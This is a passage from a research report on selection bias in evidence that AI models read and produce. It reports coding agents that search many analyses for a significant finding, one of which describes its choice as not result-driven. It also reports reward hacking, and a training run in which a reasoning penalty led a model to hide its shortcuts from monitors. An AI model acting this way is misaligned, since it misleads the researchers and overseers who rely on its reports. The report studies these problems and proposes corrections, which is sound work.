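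This suggests that these models failed to correct for selection even after the prompt pointed it out. But questions about workplace policy have no correct answer to compare with, and a good argument can reasonably change someone's mind even if a biased source chose it. The experiment therefore can't show how large the correction should have been.

The documents had less effect on newer models. Usman tested three versions of GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's Codex agent without the warning, and the full set of documents had no statistically significant effect in any of the 18 combinations of model and decision. The models may have discounted one-sided evidence, or they may have had a strong default answer about remote work. These explanations are hard to separate because a model that ignores its evidence can give the same answers as one that corrects for selection. In an earlier part of the study, the small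 model Gemma 4 chose the hybrid option in all 300 trials, regardless of which documents it had read.

Research agents also select their own evidence, because what they read first affects what they search for next. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two older open models search through sets of medical studies. Each study had a score from −1 to 1 for the direction and strength of its evidence. Listing supporting studies first instead of opposing ones changed the average score of the studies an agent opened by 0.24, although the full set was the same.

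Xiao and colleagues corrected these averages with a method that predicts the scores of unopened studies and weights the opened ones by their chance of selection. This reduced the effect of the order to 0.15 and the average error from 0.174 to 0.158. Inverse probability weighting alone had an error of 0.188, worse than the uncorrected averages, probably because the agents searched for only four rounds and a few large weights could dominate the result.

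The correction came from a separate program that had the full list of studies and each study's chance of being selected. An agent searching the open web has neither. The experiment also doesn't test whether the agents would have allowed for their own one-sided reading.

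## Published results and analyses chosen for their significance

The search agents in the last section read studies in a misleading order, but they could have opened all of them. A model that summarises the literature can't read studies that were never written up, so it may see mainly the successes. The other way selection enters AI-assisted science is when a model tries many analyses of one dataset and reports the most impressive.

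In both cases, the filter usually depends on the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less.

### How a filter on significance inflates an average

Suppose a treatment raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and 1,000 teams each compare 50 treated people with 50 untreated people. Each team's estimate has a standard error of about 0.2, so a favourable result is significant only if the estimate is at least 0.39, nearly twice the true effect. About 169 teams will get such a result, mostly through luck.

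| What journals publish | Published studies | Average published effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| Significant favourable results and a fifth of the rest | about 335 | 0.32 |
| Significant favourable results only | about 169 | 0.50 |

A model that averaged the published studies correctly would get 0.50 in the last case, two and a half times the true effect. More studies of the same size wouldn't reduce this error, but larger ones would. With 400 people in each group, an estimate of 0.14 is enough for significance. About 807 of the 1,000 teams reach it, and their estimates average 0.22.

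### Tests that usually miss the bias

Egger's test, one of the oldest and most common checks for publication bias, relies on this difference between small and large studies. It tests whether less precise studies show larger effects. However, small studies can also show larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as a more intensive treatment, and the test has little to compare if all the studies are about the same size.

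Other tests look for too many significant results. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (Schimmack, 2026) gives the example of 100 studies with average power of 50%, where power is the chance of a significant result. If half of the 50 non-significant results go unpublished, 50 of the remaining 75 studies are significant, or 67% instead of 50%. But an analyst has to estimate the power from the same filtered studies. In the earlier example with a published effect of 0.50, the true power is about 17%, but an analyst who took that effect at face value would calculate about 70%.

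Schimmack reviews earlier simulations suggesting that tests for bias rarely work on small sets of studies. In one from 1996, a standard method had less than a 25% chance of detecting extreme bias among 100 studies. In another from 2019, some methods worked when every non-significant result was missing, but their power fell sharply when as few as 10% of those results were included. Schimmack concludes that detecting bias with fewer than 100 studies is "practically impossible". In his own simulations, power was low even with 1,000 studies when the true effects varied and the data didn't meet a method's assumptions.

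A non-significant test for publication bias is therefore weak evidence that the literature is unbiased. Schimmack recommends instead estimating the amount of bias with a confidence interval, which shows readers how much bias is consistent with the data. But intervals from one common family of models contained the true amount only about half the time, while those from z-curve, a method Schimmack helped develop, contained it about as often as intended.

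### An automated review that finds bias and leaves the estimate alone

*AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out a whole meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Agents based on GPT-5.4-mini search for papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers. Ordinary software then calculates the average effect. The main test was a meta-analysis of whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than those written by people or other control messages.

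| | Human meta-analysis | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 7 | 8 |
| Effect sizes | 12 | 20 |
| Average effect, in standard deviations | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| 95% interval | −0.048 to 0.093 | 0.059 to 0.226 |
| Egger's test, p-value | 0.018 | 0.006 |

AutoSynthesis always runs Egger's test when it has enough studies. It also runs trim-and-fill, a method that adds mirror images of studies that seem to be missing and recalculates the average. In this case Egger's test showed a clear sign of possible publication bias, but the headline figure of 0.143 is unadjusted, and the paper doesn't report an adjusted one.

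The prompts help explain why. The prompt for summarising the main result contains the average effect, its interval and p-value, and measures of how much the studies differ, but nothing about publication bias. The model writes two or three sentences on bias from a separate prompt, which contains the p-value from Egger's test, the number of studies that trim-and-fill added and a risk rating, but not the adjusted average. The designers built the software to recognise publication bias and report it in its own section, so readers should see a warning, but they did not build in a correction.

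The right correction is unclear. The average effect was 0.331 for general persuasion, 0.182 for politics and −0.018 for health, so differences between topics could partly explain the Egger's test result. With eight studies, the best answer is probably a range of estimates under different assumptions about what is missing.

AutoSynthesis also filters the studies itself. It dropped 11 of 19 eligible studies because it couldn't get the numbers it needed from them. This could add to the bias if researchers who find no effect are more likely to write "no significant difference" without giving details. The system removes duplicates by comparing titles, and it seems to have counted three experiments twice, once from a journal article and once from an earlier version with a different title.

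Taherinezhad and colleagues describe the two meta-analyses as broadly similar because their averages differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance used in earlier work on reanalysis. That tolerance is too wide, because it is larger than either average. The human meta-analysis found no clear advantage for language models, whereas AutoSynthesis found a significant one.

### Do models expect experiments to succeed?

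A filtered literature could also affect a model through its training. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) argues that models trained on mostly positive papers will overestimate how often experiments work. It cites a comparison of psychology papers in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports did, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results.

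If Registered Reports and standard papers tested equally promising ideas and every positive result was published, the gap between 44% and 96% positive results would mean that journals published only about 3% of negative results. The real share is probably higher, because Registered Reports may test riskier ideas and researchers can turn a negative result into a positive one by changing the analysis.

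A language model won't necessarily be too optimistic, because its training data also includes reports of failures, such as the statistic Lee quotes that over 90% of drug candidates entering clinical trials never reach approval. A model could learn both that published experiments usually succeed and that most attempts fail, and use whichever fact fits the question.

Lee proposes a test but doesn't run it. The test would give several models the starting details of 200–500 completed clinical trials and ask them to estimate each trial's chance of success. Using only completed trials creates a selection problem in the test itself, since it leaves out trials that stopped early, often because the treatment wasn't working. Models may also have memorised the results of well-known trials.

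To test directly for optimism, the proposed measures would also need to compare the average prediction with the share of trials that succeeded. AUROC, one of the proposed measures, can't reveal optimism because it depends only on how a model ranks the trials. Another is the distribution of predictions for trials that failed, but high predictions there don't necessarily show optimism, because even an ideal forecaster gives some failed trials a good chance beforehand.

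McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, had already found traces of selection in two much older models, BERT and RoBERTa, by having them fill in the pronoun in sentences such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager." The predicted pronouns varied with the year and the country, although the sex of a random teenager hardly depends on either. McMilin's explanation is that the chance of having a Wikipedia biography depends on a person's gender, period and country together, so gender is related to date and place among people who have one, as in Berkson's paradox. Larger versions of the models showed no clear improvement.

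### Compelling findings in data without effects

When an agent analyses data itself, it can introduce the selection. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The data covered nine outcomes, including earnings, debt and health, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any of them.

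In the prompt, the agent was asked for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study. It was encouraged to explore different outcomes and groups of participants, and to discuss the exploratory nature of the result. Four agents each analysed 100 such datasets, and the table covers the usable reports. The last three columns give percentages of the reports with a significant main finding.

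| Agent | Significant main finding | Corrected for multiple tests somewhere in the report | Opening gave no concrete reason for doubt | Opening said the finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 (98%) | 58% | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 (88%) | 100% | 70% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 (74%) | 100% | 31% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 (54%) | 96% | 35% | 54% |

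If an agent had fixed its analysis before seeing the data, only about 5% of its findings would have been significant. But nine outcomes at two dates allow 18 tests, and if those tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%. Agents also looked at subgroups. In the reports with a significant finding, the median number of tests they ran, by their own count, ranged from 90 for GPT-6-Luna to 378 for Claude Opus 5.5.

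The prompt asked for something compelling, so an agent that searched for the most striking pattern was arguably following instructions. The Claude models also often said at the start of a report that their finding failed, for example because it didn't survive a correction for multiple tests. Those reports would mislead only someone who looked at nothing but the main p-value. GPT-6-Luna seldom gave such a warning.

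Gunsilius and colleagues got similar results with real data from three published experiments, on workplace wellness, mothers' finances and ethical shopping. They reshuffled who had received the treatment in the first two and invented a treatment for the third, so no effect could exist. GPT-6-Luna still reported a significant finding in 97% of 102 datasets.

Each analysis can be sound by itself. Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that GPT-6-Luna had written for a related test and ran them on new data without effects. Of the results, 4.1–5.9% were significant, about as many as chance would produce. The problem is how the agent chose the analysis, which a reviewer can't see by checking one program.

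### The selection multiplier

To correct a p-value for the choice of which analysis to report, we need to know how strongly that choice depended on the result. Suppose an analysis gives a p-value of 0.01 or less in 100 of 10,000 datasets that contain no effect. An agent reports the analysis for 40% of those 100 datasets, but for only 5% of the other 9,900.

The agent then reports the analysis 40 + 495 = 535 times, and 40 of those reports (7.5%) have a p-value of 0.01 or less. So a p-value of 0.01 reported by this agent is only as surprising as an ordinary p-value of 0.075.

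Gunsilius and colleagues define the selection multiplier, λ, as the chance of choosing the analysis when its p-value is u or less, divided by the overall chance of choosing it:

λ(u) = P(chosen | p ≤ u) / P(chosen)

In the example, it is 40% / 5.35%, or about 7.5. Bayes' rule shows why the p-value has to be multiplied by it. We want the probability of a p-value this small among the datasets where the agent chose the analysis:

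P(p ≤ u | chosen) = P(p ≤ u) × P(chosen | p ≤ u) / P(chosen)

If there is no effect and the analysis is valid, P(p ≤ u) equals u, so 1% of p-values are below 0.01 and 5% are below 0.05. The right-hand side is therefore u × λ(u).

An agent that ignores the results has a multiplier of 1, so its p-value stays the same. An agent that reports an analysis only when the p-value is u or less has the largest possible multiplier, 1/u, which raises the p-value to 1. The multiplier can be below 1 if the agent tends to avoid an analysis when its result looks good.

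### Running the agent again

For a human researcher, nobody can measure these probabilities, because people remember what they found the first time. A coding agent can start again with the same prompt and no memory of the earlier run. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate the multiplier:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and saves a program that repeats its chosen analysis.
2. The researcher draws many smaller random samples from the data, without repeating any participant.
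3. The saved program calculates a p-value for each sample. The samples go into two groups, depending on whether this p-value is at most the one originally reported.
4. New copies of the agent analyse samples from both groups from scratch.
5. Each copy describes the analysis it chose, and only then compares it with the original.

The share of copies in each group that choose the original analysis gives the multiplier. The method requires no theory of how the agent searches.

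In one application, GPT-6-Luna analysed survey data from 154,921 people in 46 countries for a fictional group that favours more open immigration. The group asked whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state and told the agent to lead with the most compelling finding. The agent tested six questions about welfare and chose support for the unemployed because it had "the clearest negative estimate". This support was lower in countries with more immigrants (p = 0.0123).

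Gunsilius and colleagues then ran 1,000 new copies of the agent, each on a random 16 of the 46 countries. The agent chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 samples (15.8%) where its p-value was at most 0.0123, and in 32 of 500 (6.4%) where it was higher. If there is no effect, the first kind of sample should occur only 1.23% of the time, so the overall chance of choosing the analysis is

0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064 = 0.0652

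The multiplier is 0.158 / 0.0652 = 2.42, so the corrected p-value is 0.0123 × 2.42, or about 0.03. This is still significant, as is the upper end of its one-sided 95% interval. The multiplier applies only once and only to this p-value, because λ depends on the value of u at which it was estimated.

GPT-6-Luna described its extra tests in this case as "a breadth check, not a result-driven decision". In the replays, however, it was more than twice as likely to choose the analysis when the result was strong, which suggests that the result did influence its decision. Measuring an agent's choices is therefore more reliable than relying on its explanation of them.

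### How well the correction works

The table shows how often each method produced a significant result in the simulated employment trial, with 240 replays for each analysis. The last two rows come from versions of the trial in which the programme actually raised employment after 12 months.

| True effect on employment | Test fixed in advance | GPT-6-Luna's own p-value | Replay correction |
|---|---|---|---|
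| None | 5% (by design) | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 6.2 percentage points | 78.8% | 100% | 49.5% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99.0% | 100% | 87.9% |

With 640 replays, the false-positive rate was 5.1%, and 5.9% on the reshuffled real data. The correction therefore removed nearly all the false findings but also missed half of the smaller real effects. A researcher who already knows which outcome matters would do much better by naming it in the prompt.

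The false-positive rate is low partly because the method treats a finding as not significant when it has no estimate. This happened in 19 of 99 cases, where the agent never chose the original analysis again, even in 640 replays. In most of the other cases, the evidence of selection was strong. Where the agent chose the original analysis again in both groups of samples, the median multiplier was 19, which would raise a p-value of 0.01 to 0.19.

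### Why the agents' own corrections fell short

The usual remedy for multiple tests is to adjust for how many were run. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. All the agents except GPT-6-Luna applied a correction of this kind in nearly every report with a significant finding.

The agents often recognised the problem, but they never returned the corrected p-value as their main result. The corrected figure appeared in the opening of only 7–25% of reports with a significant finding.

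Even a prominent correction would have lacked a firm basis, because the agents counted only the tests they ran, and their choice of tests depended on what they saw along the way. A valid correction requires a list of tests that is fixed in advance and includes everything the agent might have reported with different data.

A second application, which used data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of a minimum-wage rise in New Jersey, shows the size of the problem. GPT-6.1-Sol found that employment rose, with a p-value of 0.027. It counted 26 tests and used a Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni, which raised the p-value to 0.70. On smaller samples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194, so the corrected p-value would have been very different if the agent had happened to run more or fewer tests.

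The replay method gave 0.053. Its penalty depends on how much the result influenced the choice of analysis, not on the number of tests, so an agent that runs 25 extra checks but would have reported the same analysis anyway receives no penalty. The immigration example shows the same difference on a smaller scale. Multiplying 0.0123 by the six questions tested gives 0.074, compared with 0.03 from the replays.

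Correcting for the number of tests can hide real effects. Gunsilius and colleagues examined 49 simulated datasets that had a real effect on employment and for which GPT-6.1-Sol had reported the same analysis. The agent corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. Under its approach, 30 of the 49 findings stayed significant, compared with 39 when Gunsilius and colleagues corrected for how the agent had selected the analysis.

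### The same model, selective in one task and not in another

The prompt for the minimum-wage data included an explicit request for the "most statistically compelling finding" among defensible analyses. Three OpenAI models had multipliers of 1.72 to 1.98. GPT-6-Luna was between 2 and 12.6 times as likely to choose a particular measure of employment or way of handling restaurant chains when that option gave the most significant result. AI reviewers still judged 99.5% of GPT-6-Luna's analyses to be methodologically sound.

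Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00. It chose the same analysis about 90% of the time whether or not the result looked good, and in 97% of the replays it openly declined to lead with the most compelling result. It mentioned the famous study in 18.7% of replays, but recognising the study probably doesn't explain the result, because the multiplier was still only 1.01 when Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data.

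The same model reported a significant finding in 74% of the simulated trials with no effects. The tasks differ in several ways, so the reason for the change is unclear. A blunt request for the most significant result may have made the problem apparent to the model, while a request for something "compelling, defensible" did not. The minimum-wage task also had one question and a familiar method, which left fewer options.

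Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that told agents to adopt views for or against immigration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported significant results that matched its assigned view in 22 of 37 analyses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna never did so. However, GPT-6-Luna selected its results almost every time it was asked for a compelling finding, which a test that varied only the agent's opinions would have missed.

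### What the replay method assumes

The method works only if the original analysis is valid apart from how the agent chose it, so it can't repair a badly designed regression. It also relies on agents to describe their analyses accurately and recognise when two are the same. For the minimum-wage data, Gunsilius and colleagues had a stronger model check the agents' judgements about which analyses were the same.

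The data must also consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries, so the method doesn't cover time series. The agent has to choose the same analysis often enough to measure, which is a problem for open-ended prompts. Each replay is a complete new analysis, and the minimum-wage application used 3,000 replays.

The hardest assumption to check is that the agent is about as selective with a small sample as with the full data. In a sample one tenth of the size, a real effect is only about a third as large relative to the noise. A finding that would have led the agent to choose a different analysis in the full data may therefore be too weak to detect in the replays. More replays would measure the agent's behaviour on small samples more precisely, but they wouldn't remove this mismatch.

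The correction covers only what the agent does after receiving the prompt, so it doesn't account for a researcher rewording the request after a disappointing result. It also doesn't prevent publication bias. If a researcher ran an agent on 20 independent datasets with no real effects, corrected every p-value properly and published only the significant results, they would still have a 64% chance of publishing at least one false finding.

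## Safety evidence that records only detected failures

People who judge whether an AI system is safe rely heavily on reports of past incidents, failures caught by a monitor, and tests of what the system can do. Each kind of evidence leaves out some cases for its own reasons. Language models already help produce some of this evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses them to flag suspicious test runs, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model that treated such evidence as complete could easily conclude that a system is safer than it is.

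### Incidents that somebody noticed and reported

A failure enters an incident record only if somebody notices it and then reports it, so

recorded incidents = failures × P(noticed) × P(reported | noticed)

Suppose a company's systems fail 1,000 times in a year. People notice 40% of the failures and report a quarter of those, which makes 100 records. The next year there are 800 failures, but press coverage has made people more alert, so they notice half of them and report 40% of those. That makes 160 records, 60% more than the year before, even though failures fell by 20%. If people lost interest instead, the number of records could fall while failures increased.

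The recorded failures can also be unrepresentative of all failures. If 5% of failures are serious, and the record includes half of the serious ones but only 5% of the minor ones, about 34% of the recorded failures are serious.

This is truncation, so an empty record is weak evidence of safety unless it is known to be complete for the systems in question.

### Thirty confirmed failures and a 30% detection rate

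A monitor's confirmed cases are the failures that it flagged and a person then checked. Suppose there are 30 of them, and the monitor detects 30% of failures. Inverse probability weighting then gives an estimate of 30/0.3 = 100 failures, 70 of them undetected. Even if the detection rate is exact, chance leaves a range of roughly 70 to 130 for the total.

Measuring the detection rate requires failures known from another source. Suppose users reported 20 failures and the monitor had flagged 6 of them. The estimated detection rate is 30%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 54%, so the total number of failures could be from about 55 to 250.

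A larger sample would narrow that range, but the 20 failures are also a selected group. Users report the failures they can see, and conspicuous failures are probably easier for the monitor to catch too. Suppose the monitor catches 30% of conspicuous failures but only 5% of subtle ones, and that 27 of the 30 confirmed cases are conspicuous and 3 are subtle.

| Kind of failure | Confirmed | True detection rate | Estimated total |
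|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 27 | 30% | 90 |
| Subtle | 3 | 5% | 60 |
| Both | 30 | 20% | 150 |

An analyst who applied the users' 30% to everything would miss a third of the failures. Weighting also can't recover kinds of failure that the monitor never catches.

Checking a random sample of unflagged runs avoids much of this problem, because the analyst knows each run's chance of inclusion. Suppose a monitor flagged 200 of 10,000 runs, and reviewers find 3 failures in a random 500 of the other 9,800. That suggests about 59 undetected failures. Adding the 30 failures among the flagged runs gives a total of 89, with a 95% interval of about 42 to 201. If the reviewers found no failures in the sample, there could still be up to 59 undetected failures, using a one-sided 95% limit. The audit also covers only failures that a reviewer would recognise.

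Scaling up the count is wrong if the record is complete. If reviewers had carefully checked all 10,000 runs and found 30 failures, the best estimate would be 30, and an analyst who still divided by 0.3 would over-correct.

METR's own tests use a filter of this kind to find reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then check the flagged ones. An unflagged reward hack would count as an ordinary success and make the model look more capable than it is.

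### A penalty that changed what a model wrote

A detection rate can also go out of date when training changes the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detailed figures in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). These figures come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so they don't describe the behaviour of Gemini 4 Argon.

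The passage gives three measurements, each of something different:

- The frequency of hacking-related terms fell by 61% relative to its starting level. This measures the model's wording.
- Features of solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, again in relative terms. This measures what the model submitted.
- The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This is a share of the hacks, not of all the model's answers.

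Summarising the first figure as a 61% fall in openly discussed shortcuts has a surprising implication. The other numbers in the table follow from a starting count of 1,000 shortcuts and two assumptions.

| Shortcuts | Start of training | End, if the total rose by 26% | End, if those mentioned fell by 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 | 346 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 | 198 |
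| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 | 544 |

If mentioned shortcuts fell by 61%, the total must have fallen by 46%, even though the signs of hacking in the solutions increased. The 26% assumption fits better, because the 61% is a fall in terms, and a model can use fewer terms per mentioned shortcut. The number of shortcuts is still uncertain, since a feature associated with hacking doesn't prove that hacking occurred. But unmentioned shortcuts increased under both assumptions, to about 4.1 times their starting number under one and 1.8 times under the other.

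Someone who counted only hacking-related terms would have seen a large improvement even though the model was probably taking more shortcuts. Correcting the count with an old detection rate would not have solved the problem. A monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut, and no others, would detect 88.8% of shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end. Dividing the 801 shortcuts detected at the end by the original 88.8% would give an estimate of 902, a fall of 10% instead of a rise of 26%.

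Google could see the difference because it had evidence from the solutions as well as the reasoning, but a shortcut that left no trace in either would be missing from all three measurements. Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. This supports the idea that the penalty caused the drop, but the comparison covers only two runs.

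Similar accidents have happened elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a fault that affected 8% of Anthropic's training environments ("CoT" means chain of thought, the written reasoning). The public record of these accidents is itself filtered, because it includes only those that a developer found and disclosed. A developer that has reported no accident may not have had one, or may never have checked.

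Redwood suggests that an audit of 100 random samples of the grader's exact input would probably have caught the fault, provided the person checking knew what to look for. If 8% of samples came from faulty environments, the chance that none of the 100 would come from one is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%.

Ordinary monitoring may be less reliable for this purpose. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, which concerns another such accident, suggests that a developer would perhaps notice if its model occasionally mentioned alarming goals, but might not notice if training had made the model stop mentioning something related.

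### Tests without enough hard tasks

Capability tests have a limit at the top, so the ability of a model that passes the hardest tasks is censored.

METR expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works on it. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions from March 2026, METR (2026) uses a formula equivalent to

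P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a test's ten hardest tasks each take a person 16 hours, β is 1, and a model passes all ten. The chance of this is 0.1% if the model's time horizon h is 16 hours, 5% if it is 46 hours, and 91% if it is 1,600 hours. This chance keeps rising with h, so these tasks give a lower limit of about 46 hours and no upper limit. With one failure, the estimate from these ten tasks would be 144 hours, and with two it would be 64 hours.

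METR's suite came close to this limit in 2026. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. In March the suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a since-superseded estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

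Because there are so few long tasks, the estimate also depends heavily on how the data are analysed. The last row of the table comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), and the other rows come from METR's March analysis.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
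| Use only the private tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7 |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | Leading models fall by perhaps 30%, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |
| Take account of failed human attempts | Time horizons rise by 28–47% |

The first row is odd because a model that did strictly better would get a lower score. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow, and a shallow curve reaches the 50% mark at longer task lengths, so the estimate for the hardest tasks depends partly on the easiest ones.

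The last two rows involve selection in the human times. METR bases most task lengths on people who finished and leaves out those who failed, which is like averaging the lifetimes of only the phones that broke. In a January post on the method's limits, METR (2026) acknowledges that survival analysis would increase the estimated task lengths, but explains that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. That justifies leaving them out only if failing had nothing to do with how long they would have needed. But people are more likely to run out of time or patience on tasks that would have taken them longer.

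Errors in the task lengths create a bias in the opposite direction. METR estimates that 80% of the lengths guessed by researchers are within a factor of four of the true value. The tasks listed as longest disproportionately include ones whose lengths were guessed too high, because a high guess moves a task up the list. The net effect of the two biases is unclear.

The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time for time horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the trend too, but this is untested. The doubling time since 2024 also fell from 109 days to 89 when METR changed its task pool in January, and METR (2026) attributed the change to having no strict rule for selecting tasks.

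METR updated the measurements again in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. This raises the limit, but the lengths of the new long tasks are estimates, so errors in those lengths remain a problem. The update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

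METR also warns readers not to treat its list of results as a complete record of the most capable models, because it doesn't have time to test them all. A model given the list without this warning might take the highest score as the limit of what current AI can do.

### Evidence removed before publication

Evidence can be removed from even a thorough assessment before anyone else reads it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up AI research at the company. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

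That table makes the gaps visible, as censored rows do in a dataset. Without it, readers couldn't tell how much evidence was missing. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers, which doesn't depend directly on whether the evidence is reassuring. However, evidence of the largest gains in research speed may also be the most useful to competitors. If so, a reader relying only on the published evidence would underestimate the acceleration. METR saw the redacted material, so its conclusions don't have this particular bias, but a model checking them against the public evidence would have only a selected part of what METR saw.

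### Would a model allow for these gaps?

None of these documents tests whether a language model allows for missing failures when it analyses safety evidence. METR's November update included related tests of judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task required a model to correct for a selection rule.

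The concern is therefore inferred from other domains, mainly from the results for small models in CROWN-QA and in Usman's test with one-sided documents. The models in CROWN-QA often treated partial sources as complete. A model that did the same with an incident record would count unreported failures as evidence of safety.

Those results may not apply to the strongest current models. In CausalDS, GPT-6 Astra did well at declining to give unjustified estimates, and declining is the right response when a monitor's detection rate is unknown. But a CausalDS task comes with a background story, while a list of 30 confirmed failures may come with no account of how anyone found them.

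## How to test whether a model corrects for selection

A direct test uses data the tester has filtered, because otherwise the tester wouldn't know the right answer. The tester simulates a complete set of cases, applies a selection rule, gives the model the remaining cases, and asks an ordinary question such as "What is the mean life of devices of this kind?" The question shouldn't mention bias, because that would tell the model what it is supposed to notice.

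Real records are harder to use. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025), which studies gaps in clinical records, acknowledges that researchers can't impose a chosen kind of missingness on observational data. A tester could instead delete rows from a real table by a known rule, but the table must start out complete, which rules out the survivor-only financial datasets that Kong and colleagues criticise.

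### The same four numbers under different rules

The device data from the first section make a convenient matched set. The model always sees failure times of 2, 4, 5 and 9 months and a statement that lifetimes are exponential. Only the description of the record changes:

- All the devices failed, and all are listed. The best estimate is 5 months.
- Six other devices still worked when the test ended at 12 months. The best estimate is 23 months.
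- The log includes only devices that failed within 12 months. The best estimate is about 11.8 months.
- An engineer picked these four at random from ten devices, all of which failed. The best estimate is 5 months.

The last version uses a filter that does not bias the answer, to identify models that adjust whenever a record is partial without working out what the filter did.

The full test needs many such sets, with different numbers and settings. The naive estimate should be too high in some of them. Otherwise, a model could do well by always answering above the naive estimate. Each setting should also appear with every rule, because names can affect answers. Du and colleagues gave models data on a drink called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old, judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed.

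### From a stated rule to no clue at all

*Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018), an economics paper, argues that people are most likely to neglect selection when nothing in the data reminds them of it. A test should therefore vary how openly it signals the selection rule. The table shows this variation for the version with six working devices.

| Signal | What the model receives besides the failure times | Right response |
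|---|---|---|
| Stated | A sentence saying that six others still worked at 12 months | 23 months |
| Implied by the source | The heading "Interim failure report, month 12, ten units on test" | 23 months |
| Discoverable by a query | Access to a separate file that lists every unit on test and its status | Open the file, then answer 23 months |
| Absent | Nothing | Ask about other devices, or answer "5 months if these are all of them" |

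When there is no signal, the prompt is the same whether or not other devices exist, so a fair test can't demand different answers.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a useful template for tests with discoverable rules, although it isn't about selection. Agents work through industrial quality-control tasks in which one check, such as whether a gauge measures reliably, determines whether the next analysis is valid. The datasets come in pairs that bring the agent to the same step, but the check passes in one and fails in the other. Across 13 recent models, agents made the right choice 92% of the time when the analysis should go ahead and 19% when it shouldn't. In a selection test, the check would be whether the failure file contains every device.

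### A score for the size of the correction

The correction score measures how far a model moves from the naive estimate towards the correct one:

correction score = (model's estimate − naive estimate) / (correct estimate − naive estimate)

A score of 0 means no correction and 1 means a full correction. Scores above 1 mean over-correction, and negative scores mean that the model adjusted in the wrong direction. Suppose a model answers 14 months:

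| Version | Naive estimate | Correct estimate | Score for 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six devices still working | 5 | 23 | 9/18 = 0.5 |
| Only failures logged | 5 | 11.8 | 9/6.8 = 1.3 |
| All devices failed and listed | 5 | 5 | Undefined (9 months too high) |

The same answer is half the right correction in the first version, somewhat too much in the second, and pure over-correction in the third.

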